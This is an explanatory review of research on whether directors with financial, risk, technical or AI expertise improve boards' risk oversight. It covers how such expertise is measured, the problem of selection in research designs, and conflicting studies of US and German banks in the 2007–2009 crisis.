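# Director Expertise and Its Effect on Risk Oversight, from Banks to AI Developers

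## What can an expert director do that others cannot?

Director expertise is knowledge, from education or work, that lets a board member judge a matter without relying wholly on the company's managers. Investors, regulators and courts press companies to recruit directors with expertise in finance and accounting and, more recently, in fields such as cybersecurity, climate and product safety. Most of the research on whether this helps concerns banks, listed companies' audit committees, and cybersecurity. There is far less evidence on whether it helps companies that develop advanced AI systems.

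### Boards, managers and independent directors

Under the law of almost every US state, a corporation's board of directors has authority over all of its business, but in practice the board hands daily operations to the chief executive and other senior managers. *Expert Directors* (Edwards, 2019) divides the board's work into three functions. Boards monitor managers, provide services to the company such as advice, and decide matters in which managers have a personal stake, such as who should be chief executive and what to pay that person. The law also reserves a few other decisions for the board, such as approving mergers and paying dividends.

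An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies that list their shares on it to have a majority of independent directors. Its fixed tests exclude anyone who, within the past three years, worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, not counting directors' fees and pensions. Owning stock, even a great deal, does not by itself disqualify anyone, because the rules concern independence from management. So a director can owe nothing to the chief executive and still look at the company as a shareholder would. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, applies a wider test in *Corporate governance* (2026), where undue influence from owners or politicians also counts against independence. Privately held companies are not subject to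 exchange rules.

Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who study one subject and report back. A company listed on the NYSE normally needs an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors, as well as one committee for executive pay and one for finding new directors. Only independent directors may sit on these committees. The Basel Committee wants every systemically important bank to have a risk committee, with an independent chair and some members with experience in risk management.

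Risk management is the managers' job of identifying the risks the company runs, measuring them and keeping them within limits. Risk oversight is the board's job of setting those limits, checking that managers keep to them, and stepping in when they do not. In a bank, managers choose which property developers to lend to. The board decides how much of the bank's lending may go to property, expects to hear when lending passes that limit, and can dismiss the executives who let it happen. The NYSE's commentary makes the same distinction, assigning senior management to assess and manage risk and the audit committee to discuss the policies that govern how they do it.

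Directors depend on managers for most of what they know. The Bank for International Settlements' *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary of Basel Committee guidance, makes senior management responsible for informing the board, including about breaches of risk limits. Expertise matters because the board must therefore check managers' work using reports that the managers themselves write.

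### Four kinds of expertise

Researchers have studied financial and accounting expertise most, though they do not agree on how to define it. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, count an independent director as a financial expert if he or she works in a financial institution, holds a finance role elsewhere, teaches finance, accounting, economics or business at a university, or invests professionally. This definition includes hedge fund managers and economics professors who may never have prepared a set of accounts. Even so, only 27% of independent directors at the US financial institutions in their sample were experts in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had no independent financial expert.

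Risk-management expertise is narrower. A career lender knows how to judge a borrower but may not know how to do a risk manager's work, which is to add up thousands of loans, estimate how many would fail together, and compare the total loss with what the bank could survive.

Technical expertise is knowledge of the product or process that creates the danger. After the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner, pension funds that held Boeing shares sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. In the $237 million settlement, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with expertise in airplane safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight (Shapira and Nili 2024, *Specialist Directors*). At an AI developer, technical expertise would mean knowing how machine-learning systems work and, separately, how they fail.

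Firm-specific knowledge is knowledge of one company's operations, people and systems. Edwards uses cybersecurity to distinguish it from knowledge of the field. An outsider can bring to the board an understanding of which tricks hackers currently favour, but knowledge of how secure this company's servers are is firm-specific. The people who have the most firm-specific knowledge tend to be employees, whom the listing rules do not count as independent.

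### How expertise could lower risk

Every director has to gather and digest information, which takes time that part-time directors do not have. Edwards argues that an expert's existing knowledge replaces some of this time-consuming inquiry. He expects the benefit to be greatest when a risk is hard to quantify but could be catastrophic, and when a director with ordinary business experience could not tell whether managers are handling it sensibly. Financial misreporting meets both conditions, since even trained auditors struggle to discover it, and so does a serious data breach. An AI developer's most dangerous failures seem to meet them too, though Edwards does not discuss them.

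The simplest advantage an expert director has is in interpreting reports. Suppose a bank's managers report that mortgage losses are low and lending is within its limits. A generalist would see good news, but a director who has run a mortgage business may notice that the loans are all less than two years old, too young for many borrowers to have fallen behind.

Expert directors can also ask better questions. Shapira and Nili argue that even a highly motivated director who lacks relevant skills or experience will struggle to ask the right questions, process the answers and anticipate problems. Follow-up questions matter more than the opening question, which any director can read off a briefing paper. If a director asks whether the bank has tested its mortgages against a fall in house prices, managers can truthfully say that it has. The director needs some knowledge to then ask how large a fall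 they assumed, and whether they assumed it in every region at once.

Expertise also gives a director more standing to challenge managers. Edwards points out that a director without a grounding in financial reporting may be unable to stand up to a manager who is exaggerating the results. An expert is harder to dismiss, and managers who expect an informed reader may prepare a more candid report. Researchers can hardly observe this effect on reports, because when it works there is no confrontation to record.

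Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas, in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, suggest that financial experts on the board also reassure outside investors, who then need to spend less on checking the bank's figures. A weakened bank could therefore raise new money from them sooner and spend less time exposed to the next shock.

### How expertise could raise risk

Experts can be confidently wrong. John Almandoz and András Tilcsik interviewed chief executives and directors of US community banks for *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016), which they summarise in the LSE Business Review. One chief executive said that boards with many bankers are a little more aggressive about lending because the bankers trust their own background, while people from other trades tend to be more cautious. Directors with banking careers expressed a belief that "almost every deal is doable".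 Almandoz and Tilcsik also describe entrenchment, the habit of seeing a new situation through the patterns of an old one. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015), Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck found that more financial expertise went with more risk and no better performance at 200 German cooperative banks. They too suggest overconfidence as the reason.

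Appointing an expert can weaken oversight if the other directors stop speaking up. Shapira and Nili call this "authority bias" and list it among the dangers of appointing specialists. A board that used to debate cybersecurity, even clumsily, may stop once it has a cybersecurity director to defer to. In the community banks, Almandoz and Tilcsik heard that non-bankers respected colleagues with long banking careers too much to challenge them.

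A study of 1,307 banks between 1996 and 2012 found no clear overall link between the share of bankers on a bank's board and the bank's survival. Only at banks facing high uncertainty, identified by rapid growth, unusual borrowers or intense local competition, was a higher share of bankers associated with a higher chance of failure. Banks choose their directors, so this pattern does not prove that the bankers caused the failures. AI developers also face rapid growth and high uncertainty, but the experts in this study were lenders on the boards of small banks. The findings still suggest caution about filling an AI developer's board with people from a single profession. They give no reason to leave out a lone safety specialist, because most of the banks had at least two bankers among about ten directors, and the study recommends balancing experts rather than avoiding them.

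An expert can also raise risk without making any mistake, by recognising a gamble that pays the shareholders at someone else's expense.

### A bank with two projects

A hypothetical bank has 100 in assets and owes 95 to depositors. The remaining 5 is equity, the shareholders' own stake. The bank can choose one of two projects. Project A gains 1 for certain. Project B is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12. Ignoring interest, the money divides as follows.

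| | Total assets | Depositors' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 101 | 95 | 6 |
| Project B, if it gains | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| Project B, if it loses | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| Project B, on average | 99 | 91.5 | 7.5 |

Depositors have first claim on the bank's assets, and shareholders own whatever is left, which economists call a residual claim. If project B loses, the bank is 7 short of what it owes. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not have to cover the shortfall. They therefore expect 7.5 from project B and 6 from project A, even though the bank's expected assets are lower with B, at 99 against 101. Their extra 1.5 comes out of the 3.5 that depositors can expect to lose. Economists call this risk-shifting.

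Depositors who understood the choice would demand more interest or move their money elsewhere. Deposit insurance removes their reason to do so, because the insurer covers the missing 7. Minton and colleagues, citing a 1977 paper by the economist Robert Merton, describe the guarantee as a put option for shareholders, which is a right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value has fallen. Here the shareholders can in effect hand over assets worth 88 to settle a debt of 95. Large banks may also have an unwritten guarantee if everyone expects the government to rescue them.

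A financial expert on the board can calculate what B is worth to shareholders. A generalist might reject B because a possible loss of 12 sounds alarming in a bank with 5 of equity, or approve it because the managers like it. If the expert believes her duty is to shareholders, she should vote for B, even if she is careful and independent of the chief executive.

The result depends on shareholders having little to lose. With 8 of equity instead of 5, they would expect 9 from either project, and with more than 8 they would prefer A. This is one reason regulators set minimum levels of capital, the cushion that equity provides. Shareholders may also value the bank's survival, since a failed bank loses its future profits, or "charter value". If they value those profits at more than 3, they would prefer A even with equity of 5, because B has a 50% chance of losing them. A director may also put others'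 interests ahead of the shareholders'. The Basel Committee holds that, at retail banks in particular, shareholders' interests should come second to depositors'. An expert who accepted that would use the same knowledge to vote against B.

An overconfident expert can also choose B. If she puts the chance of loss at 30% when it is really 50%, she will expect the bank to end up with 103.4 and will sincerely believe that B is better for the bank as a whole. An observer could not tell her vote from that of the expert who calculated correctly on the shareholders' behalf. In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Minton and colleagues suggest that experts may support risk because they are loyal to shareholders, who hold a residual claim, or because they are familiar with complex instruments. They leave it to later research to decide between the two explanations.

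An AI developer has no depositors or deposit insurance, but its shareholders, like a bank's, have limited liability. If one of its systems did more damage to outsiders than the company could pay for, shareholders would bear only part of the loss, though they would have collected the full gain had the release gone well. This gives them the same incentive to take risks as bank shareholders, but nobody can estimate the probability and size of such harms as confidently as the example assumes.

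For banks, the two arguments lead to opposite predictions. If financial experts mainly understand risk better, banks with more of them among their independent directors should hold more capital, avoid unprofitable bets, and lose less in a crisis. Gilani and colleagues report evidence for the prediction about capital from 572 US banks between 2001 and 2014. If experts mainly help shareholders profit from gambles, the same banks should hold less capital, have more volatile share prices, do well while markets rise, and fall further when they collapse. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found results closer to this second pattern around the crisis of 2007–2008.

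## How is a director's expertise measured, and how is its effect isolated?

To test these predictions, researchers have to decide which directors are experts, then show that any difference comes from the experts rather than from something else about the companies that hired them. Researchers have no direct test of what directors know, so they infer it from directors' careers and from what companies write about them. Who counts as an expert can change a great deal depending on the source.

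### Biographies and career databases

Before its annual meeting, a listed US company sends shareholders a proxy statement that describes its directors. Since 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has required companies to give the specific experience, qualifications, attributes or skills that led them to nominate each person. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018), in *Director skill sets*, used these explanations to measure directors' skills. They coded skills by hand for 2010, built a dictionary of the words and phrases that most often went with each of 20 skills, and used it to identify skills in the statements of 1,031 companies from 2010 to 2013. The average director had about three skills. Every board had someone with finance and accounting skills, but only 27.6% had someone with risk-management skills. The sample leaves out banks and other financial companies,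 so these figures do not describe the boards in most research on risk-taking.

Companies' explanations for nominating a director can reveal expertise that a job title doesn't show. In 2010 the department store chain J.C. Penney nominated R. Gerald Turner, who had been president of Southern Methodist University since 1995. A researcher working from his job history would struggle to see what he offered a retailer. The company cited his insight into younger customers, his experience managing a complex organisation, and his knowledge of governance and pay from other boards.

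This measure is limited because the company is arguing for its own nominee, and a dictionary search counts a phrase whether the director's knowledge is deep or shallow. Adams and colleagues found that the listed skills changed 20% of the time when the same director appeared in consecutive years. They think this is because companies' reasons for wanting a director change with circumstances, which may well be right. But people rarely gain or lose a field of expertise within a year, so much of this change is noise if the goal is to measure knowledge.

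Commercial databases save researchers from reading thousands of statements. BoardEx records directors' careers and the dates on which they joined and left boards. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, sells data on independence and committee seats. Both are good at recording where someone worked and when, but they mislead researchers who treat a job title as proof of knowledge. Under the definition that Minton and colleagues used, a bank's head of marketing would seem to count as a financial expert because she works in a financial institution, while a retired engineer who had taught himself to read a bank's accounts would not.

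### Skills matrices

A skills matrix is a table, usually with directors down one side and skills along the other, in which the company ticks the skills each director has. No US rule requires companies to publish one, but investors have pressed for them. In September 2017 the New York City Comptroller, Scott Stringer, and the city's pension funds wrote to 151 companies asking for directors' skills, gender and race in this format. The letters had some force because shareholders at these companies had either gained or voted for "proxy access", the right to put their own candidates on the company's ballot. According to Morrison (2017), in *NYC Comptroller Launches Boardroom Accountability 2.0*, 139 of the companies had adopted it after the funds proposed it. At the other 12, a majority of shareholders had voted for it but the board had not yet acted.

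The law firm Davis Polk's *Comptroller's Office Details Results of Its Boardroom Accountability Project 2.0* reports that 80% of the companies responded and that the Comptroller's staff held discussions with 85 companies. The campaign aimed largely at diversity and openness. It asked companies to publish their view of their directors' skills but did not require anyone to check it.

Becher, Lowry and Wilson (2025), in *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, searched the proxy statements of the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies. They found matrices at fewer than 5% of companies in 2011 and nearly 65%, or 837 companies, in 2021. The Comptroller's letters reached far fewer companies, so they can directly explain only part of the growth.

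Matrices contain information that biographies leave out. Becher and colleagues found only 62% of the average director's matrix skills in the director's biography, even when they matched related terms generously. The missing 38% could be real skills left out for lack of space, or skills the company exaggerated. The tick is the same whether a director spent a career in cybersecurity or took a two-day course.

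To estimate how much companies exaggerate their directors' skills, they used two tests. One looks for a director who suddenly gains a skill in this year's matrix that the company lacked and its peers had. The other looks for a director who sits on two boards that both list a skill in their matrices, but only one of which credits the director with it. By these tests, 9–10% of the yearly entries for individual directors were window dressing. Both tests are rough, since a director may really have learned something, and two companies may reasonably set different standards. Neither can catch a skill that a company exaggerated from the first year and that no other company contradicts.

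Companies have a reason to inflate their directors' skills. Publishing a skills matrix raised shareholders' votes for directors, and ISS and the investors who tend to follow its recommendations did not discount inflated skills. Companies also inflated skills more often after poor results or pressure from activist shareholders, which complicates research on whether experts improve results.

Even an honestly completed skills matrix can be too generous to be useful. *Hundreds of Companies Disclose Board Skills Matrices*, by the data company Equilar, found finance experience marked for 75% of 2,788 board seats. The credit bureau Equifax marked all 11 of its directors as having it in its 2017 proxy statement. Both shares are far above the 27% that Minton and colleagues counted as financial experts at financial institutions, where one would expect more.

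The US business research group The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) calls self-reporting "a major caveat" and says that skills matrices often signal a company's priorities as much as verified abilities. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports a similar concern about technology skills. Some of the large investors the accounting firm interviewed in late 2025 said that the word "technology" in a matrix may no longer be specific enough.

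### Classification by language models

Researchers can now ask a language model to read every director's biography and apply the same definition of expertise to each. The company then no longer decides what counts as a skill, though the model still depends on what the company chose to write.

The index and research company MSCI used OpenAI's GPT-4 to classify the AI expertise of 24,035 directors worldwide from their biographies (*GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI*, 2024). It separated direct expertise in developing and applying AI from "transferable" expertise that gives a foundation for understanding AI, such as a mathematics degree, and "ancillary" expertise related to AI's consequences, such as work in data privacy. Only 2.4% of directors had direct expertise.

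*Enhancing AI Governance*, a later MSCI study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, used GPT-5 to identify AI experts among 14,528 directors who served at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed markets between December 2021 and June 2025. Three copies of the model read each director's biography and voted yes or no. The instructions counted hands-on work, senior roles, regulation and investment in AI, as well as advanced degrees, but not bachelor's degrees or experience gained only by sitting on a board. The study identified 286 experts, or 2% of directors. The share of boards with at least one expert rose from 15% to 25%, although at many of them the expert failed the study's further tests of independence and influence.

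### Why counts of AI experts differ

Published figures for AI expertise on boards range from about 2% to 25%. The Conference Board reported in April 2026 that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed AI expertise for 2.7% of their directors, up from 1.5% in 2021. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* cites an unnamed report for a figure of 13% of S&P 500 boards. The figure and wording match *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* (Nikitas), a memo from ISS-Corporate, the arm of ISS that advises companies. The memo covers proxy statements from September 2022 to September 2023. ISS-Corporate's *AI in Focus in 2025* (Rizak and Lomax, 2025) gives a newer figure of 20% for 2024. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 16% of a much wider group of US companies disclosed a director with AI skills.

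| Source | Who was covered | What counts as AI expertise | Share of directors | Share of boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI | 24,035 directors worldwide, March 2024 | Direct expertise in developing or applying AI | 2.4% | About 20% |
| Tufford and colleagues | 14,528 directors in developed markets, 2021–2025 | Substantial work or advanced study; board seats excluded | 2% | 15%, rising to 25% |
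| The Conference Board | S&P 500, December 2025 | Whatever the company discloses | 2.7% | Not given |
| Nikitas | S&P 500, 2022–2023 | A job, title, board seat or certificate in AI or a relevant industry | Not given | 13% |
| Rizak and Lomax | S&P 500, 2024 | As for Nikitas | Not given | 20% |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | "Specialized AI skills" that the company discloses | Not given | 16% |

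Most of the gap arises because some studies report the share of directors who are experts, while others report the share of boards with at least one expert. If 2% of directors are experts and they are spread randomly across boards of eleven, about 20% of boards will have at least one.

The reported share of AI experts fell from 2.4% to 2% between the two MSCI studies because they treated missing biographies differently. The 2024 exercise left out directors without a biography. Tufford and colleagues could not find one for 3,028 people, 21% of their sample, and classed them all as non-experts. Without these people, their share would have been 286 of 11,500, or 2.5%.

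Studies also differ in whom they count as an AI expert. ISS-Corporate included anyone who had worked for an AI company in any job or sat on its board, so a finance director at a chip designer might qualify. MSCI's instructions to GPT-5 would exclude someone whose only link to AI was a board seat. ISS-Corporate still found fewer boards with experts, probably because its staff looked for mentions of AI in proxy statements, while a language model can recognise a career in machine translation that the company never labelled as AI.

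The rise from 15% to 25% of boards is harder to interpret. Directors' biographies began to mention AI more often once it became fashionable, so Tufford and colleagues used each person's latest biography for the whole period. This prevents a serving director from being counted as a new expert just because their biography was rewritten. But the latest biography of a director who retired in 2022 may predate the AI boom. The model may therefore have missed experts on some of the early boards, which would make the growth look larger than it was.

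### What a small error rate does

Tufford and colleagues checked GPT-5 against analysts' reading of 254 randomly chosen biographies and found it 97% accurate. But only 2% of directors are experts, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 98% of the time. An error rate of 3% over 11,500 biographies would mean about 345 mistakes, more than the 286 experts the study counted. The accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish experts the model missed from non-experts it flagged, and these two mistakes have very different consequences.

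Suppose that 20 of 1,000 directors are true AI experts. A classifier finds 18 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the remaining 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True experts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Others | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels 978 of the 1,000 directors correctly (97.8%), but only 18 of the 38 it flags as experts (47%) are experts. Suppose that having a true expert on the board lowers a company's chance of a serious failure by 10 percentage points, and that other directors make no difference. The flagged directors then lower it by 4.7 points on average, because more than half of them aren't experts, and the unflagged directors lower it by almost nothing. A researcher who compares the two groups will report an effect of 4.7 points, about half the true one, and in a small sample may be unable to distinguish it from zero.

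The same classifier would do much better if the skill were common. If 270 of the 1,000 directors were financial experts and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 258 people, and 243 of them (94%) would be experts. The comparison would then show about nine-tenths of the true effect. Methods that work well enough for financial experts on bank boards can therefore fail for AI experts, and would do even worse for AI safety experts, who are presumably rarer.

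The example assumes that the mistakes are random. If companies exaggerate directors' skills after a bad year, as Becher and colleagues found with matrices, more of the false experts will be at troubled companies. A researcher could then conclude that experts cause trouble, even if they have no effect or help.

### The selection problem

Even perfect data on expertise would not show whether experts change anything, because companies choose their directors. Suppose a bank decides to double its lending to property developers and therefore appoints a retired property lender to its board. The lending decision makes the bank riskier, but a researcher comparing banks would find more risk at those with property experts even if the new director had no influence.

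Selection can bias a simple comparison in either direction. An expert with several offers may turn down a company whose accounts worry her, so experts may end up at safer companies. A bank that has just lost money may appoint a risk manager to reassure its supervisors, which would link risk expertise to poor results. Unless readers know which of these happened, they cannot tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the effect of expertise.

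A director also usually has several skills. A former bank chief executive brings knowledge of lending, experience of running a company and a network of contacts, and a researcher who labels her a financial expert will attribute their combined effect to financial expertise. Adams and colleagues suggest that the value of one skill depends on the others on the board, which may explain why studies of single skills disagree. In their sample, companies performed better when directors' skills overlapped more, but a wider spread of skills was not associated with better performance. They suggest that directors with common ground make decisions more easily. Companies chose these combinations too, so the overlap may not have caused the better performance.

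### Research designs

Most studies first adjust for measurable differences between companies, such as size and debt. This does not account for unmeasured differences, such as managers' appetite for risk. Company fixed effects deal with some of these by comparing each company only with itself at other times. For example, if a bank has always been cautious, its caution does not affect the comparison.

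Fixed effects do not control for anything that changes when the expert arrives. In the property example, the bank's risk rises in the same year that the lender joins, so comparing the bank with itself over time still makes the director look responsible. The method also makes measurement errors worse, because it relies only on changes in a company's recorded expertise, and some of those are only changes in wording. Real changes are scarce. The Conference Board found that 44% of S&P 500 companies appointed no new director in 2025.

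Companies usually choose their own directors, but a law can force some to appoint experts while others already have them. Researchers can then compare how the two groups change afterwards, a design called difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The best-known case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which pushed US companies towards financial experts on their audit committees. But Congress passed it after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the Act also changed the rules for auditors and executives, so any later improvement is difficult to credit to the experts alone. Companies may also comply by deciding that an existing director meets the definition of an expert. Those that do recruit may settle for someone they would not otherwise have wanted, whose effect may differ from that of an expert they sought out.

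An instrument is a factor that makes a company more likely to have an expert but has no other connection to the outcome. A researcher might use the number of bankers living near a company's headquarters, since directors often live nearby. But companies near many bankers may also borrow more easily, which affects their risk whoever sits on the board. Becher and colleagues studied how publishing a matrix affects shareholders' votes, using as an instrument whether a company's directors also sat on other boards that published one. This instrument could fail if directors with several seats attract votes for other reasons, such as being better known. Researchers can use data to test whether an instrument affects the choice of directors, but they usually have to argue that it affects the outcome in no other way.

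Sudden deaths come closest to removing directors at random. A director who dies unexpectedly leaves for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, so researchers can compare what happens after an expert dies with what happens after another director dies. Such deaths are rare, and most of the directors who die are old. The company also loses the director's contacts and authority along with their expertise, and it may appoint a similar replacement within months, before any change in risk appears. Many studies therefore look at the share price in the days after the death, which measures what investors thought the director was worth and may reveal little about risk.

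The method is of little use for AI. Tufford and colleagues identified only 286 experts, most of them at companies that do not develop advanced AI, and too few are likely to die suddenly in office to support a comparison. Privately held developers have no daily share price and do not have to publish proxy statements, so most of the data described here does not exist for them.

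## Did banks with financial experts on their boards fare better in the 2007–2009 crisis?

The crisis of 2007–2009 hit banks in many countries at about the same time, so researchers could compare how banks fared according to who sat on their boards beforehand. Their findings conflict. Minton and colleagues found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors lost more of their market value in 2007 and 2008. Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, found that US banks with more experienced directors lost less over the same two years. German studies conflict similarly. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whom each study counted as an expert and whose money the directors were looking after.

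### US banks with more experts lost more

In an October 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues studied US financial institutions with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. The sample had between 193 and 322 institutions each year. About three-quarters were commercial banks, and nearly all the rest were savings and loan associations, which mainly make mortgage loans. The median institution had $2.9 billion in assets at the end of 2006.

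Only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers and 6% were investment bankers, while 38% were executives of other financial companies and 31% held finance jobs at non-financial companies. In 2006, two of JPMorgan Chase's 12 independent directors were experts. One had run a retirement fund company and the other headed an investment firm.

The researchers compared institutions with different percentages of experts among their independent directors, adjusting for factors such as size and board independence. The table converts their estimates into the difference associated with one more expert among ten independent directors. "Larger" institutions are those with assets above the median of roughly $3 billion. Tier 1 capital is the funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs a bank's losses first.

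| One more expert in ten goes with | All institutions | Larger institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price return, 2007–2008 | −2.8 points | −4.8 points |
| The same, adjusting also for loans, deposits and mortgage exposure | −1.5 points* | −3.8 points |
| Tier 1 capital ratio, 2006 (commercial banks only) | −0.11 points* | −0.18 points |
| Daily share-price volatility, 2003–2006 | +0.016 points | +0.029 points |
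| Daily share-price volatility, 2007–2008 | +0.074 points* | +0.12 points |
| Share-price return, 2006 | +1.3 points | +0.6 points* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero, even at the lenient 10% level.

The average institution lost 40% of its market value in 2007 and 2008, so an extra 3 to 5 points is a noticeable loss but a small part of the total. Results for firm value, measured as market value relative to accounting value, are in the same direction but cover only 53 larger institutions.

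The evidence linking financial experts to more risk before the crisis is weaker than the summary suggests. Daily volatility averaged 1.6% between 2003 and 2006, so an increase of 0.016 percentage points is about a hundredth of the average. The lower capital ratio at larger banks matters more, because capital absorbs losses when loans go bad.

Banks with more financial experts on their boards did not hold noticeably more or fewer property loans, the loans that did the most damage in the crisis. A bank with ten percentage points more of its assets in these loans did almost 10 points worse. Minton and colleagues suggest that boards have more say over how a bank raises money than over what it does with it. If so, even a very capable expert would have had little chance to stop the lending.

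This also makes the second row of the table hard to interpret. Once the researchers adjusted for mortgage exposure and similar differences, the link between experts and crisis losses across all institutions roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that experts may have sat more often on the boards of banks with a lot of property lending, but their test found no such link. Missing data also cut the adjusted sample from 213 institutions to 175, so the weaker result may partly reflect which ones dropped out.

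The researchers could not show that the experts caused the losses. Boards changed too little from year to year to compare each bank with itself over time, and the researchers had no instrumental variable. They acknowledge that a bank with a large appetite for risk may have recruited more experts, and that it might have done even worse without them.

### How the findings changed between drafts

One version of this selection problem is that a powerful chief executive chooses a risky strategy and then recruits experts to approve it. If that explained the results, the link between experts and risk should be strongest where the chief executive dominates the board. Minton and colleagues left the question open in their October 2010 draft, reported no evidence for this explanation in a June 2011 summary, and concluded in their 2014 article that powerful chief executives do not drive the results.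 Other kinds of selection remain possible. For example, shareholders who wanted more risk could have backed both the strategy and the experts without pressure from the chief executive.

The researchers also became more cautious about the years before the crisis. In 2010 they wrote that expertise went with better share-price performance in those years. In the 2014 article they call that association weak, while describing the link with poor performance during the crisis as strong. This matters because the earlier gains are the main evidence that experts were serving shareholders well when they supported risk. Even in the 2010 draft, the gain in 2006 was clear across all institutions but not among the larger ones, where the crisis losses were worst.

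In August 2010 Minton and colleagues reported that banks with more financial experts on their boards were more likely to receive money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), through which the US Treasury supported banks in the crisis. That version covered 2001 to 2008. By October they had dropped the first two years, for which their database covered fewer and possibly unrepresentative companies, and they no longer found the link. The 2011 summary concentrates on commercial banks, though its results held when the researchers added the other institutions or left out the largest US banks.

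### Cooperative banks in Germany

Froneberg and colleagues also found more risk where boards had more experts, but they studied very different banks and experts. They followed 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Each bank lends mostly to households and smaller companies in one region. Its members own it and have equal votes however much they have invested. The study measured expertise on each bank's supervisory board, which oversees a separate board of managers.

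On average, 48% of supervisory board members counted as financial experts. This is far above the US figure because the definition is so broad, covering bank employees, company managers, public treasurers, politicians and the self-employed. Froneberg and colleagues reason that business owners know something about finance because German commercial law requires them to keep accounts. Self-employed people held about 40% of the seats, so most of the experts were local entrepreneurs.

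When the researchers sorted the banks into four groups by board expertise, the group with the most experts was the riskiest. In that group, experts made up 77% of the board and provisions for bad loans came to 3.1% of lending, compared with 20% and 2.2% in the group with the fewest experts. The average z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall before losses used up its capital, was 19 in the group with the most experts and 25 in the group with the fewest. Profits were highest at banks where about 40% of the board were experts.

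After adjusting for size, growth, location and other differences, having ten percentage points more experts from outside the bank was associated with provisions for bad loans about 0.12 points higher and a z-score about one point lower. Profits did not differ significantly, despite the extra risk. The link with bad loans also held among 150 banks that had not merged with others, but the link with the z-score did not.

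Troubled banks may have recruited experts because they were in trouble. Froneberg and colleagues argued against this explanation because most board members had joined before the crisis, and annual reports showed no difference in stated strategy between banks with many experts and banks with few, but they could not rule it out. Their statistical model also relies on differences between banks as well as changes within each bank over time, so a lasting difference, such as a tradition of lending to riskier local businesses, could still produce the pattern.

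### Studies in which experience helped

For each of 398 US banks, Fernandes and Fich averaged the years that outside directors had spent working in the financial sector or sitting on the board of a financial company. At the end of 2006 the average across banks was 8.8 years, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A bank one standard deviation above the average had returns about 4 percentage points higher in 2007 and 2008. Experience made no difference to returns between 2004 and 2006, so the more experienced boards do not seem to have given up earlier returns for their later resilience.

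In their data, 4.7% of banks whose directors had less than the median experience failed, against 1% of the others. If the two halves were equal in size, that is about nine failures against two, so a few different outcomes would have changed the gap considerably. After adjusting for size and governance, they estimated that one standard deviation more experience lowered the chance of failure by about 1.5 percentage points, from around 3%. Banks with more experienced boards were not significantly less likely to receive TARP money, but those that did received less relative to their assets.

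Fernandes and Fich adjusted mainly for size and governance features, while Minton and colleagues also adjusted for capital and how closely a bank's shares followed the market. Fernandes and Fich therefore do less to rule out that experienced directors sat at banks that were safer for other reasons.

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied Germany's 29 largest banks. Thirteen were mainly state-owned, and most of these were *Landesbanken*, regional public banks that had expanded into international lending. The researchers collected the biographies of 593 supervisory board members and scored each member out of 14, with up to three points for education, six for experience in finance and five for experience in management, as they explained on the research site VoxEU. For instance, a member earned one point for having some banking experience and another for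 having worked in financial markets.

Boards of private banks scored higher than those of state-owned banks on every part of the index. Adjusted for size, state-owned banks' losses and write-downs from the start of 2007 to September 2008 averaged three times those of private banks. Across the 25 banks for which Hau and Thum could calculate losses, banks whose boards had less financial competence tended to have larger losses.

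Hau and Thum used the number of politically appointed board members as an instrument to show that incompetence caused the losses. But political appointments may be linked to losses in other ways, since a government that puts politicians on a bank's board may also want the bank to lend to favoured projects, or may lead its managers to expect a rescue. Hau and Thum did check whether low executive pay held state banks back, and found it only 9.5% lower than at private banks. With 25 banks, though, they could hardly separate incompetent oversight from the other effects of state ownership.

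Vicente Cuñat and Luis Garicano reported a similar pattern at Spain's savings banks, where regional politicians had a lot of influence. Savings banks tended to have more bad loans if their chairman lacked banking experience, lacked postgraduate education or had been a political appointee. The study covers chairmen, who had much more power than ordinary directors.

The main studies compare as follows.

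| Study | Banks | Who counted as an expert | What went with more expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minton and colleagues | US institutions above $1 billion in assets, 2003–2008 | Independent directors in finance jobs, finance-related teaching or professional investing | Lower capital at larger banks; larger crisis losses |
| Fernandes and Fich | 398 US banks, 2006–2008 | Years in finance or on financial companies' boards | Smaller crisis losses; fewer failures |
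| Hau and Thum | 29 largest German banks, 2007–2008 | Points for education, finance and management experience | Smaller crisis losses |
| Froneberg and colleagues | 200 German cooperative banks, 2004–2009 | Finance and management jobs, business owners, politicians | More bad loans; no higher profits |
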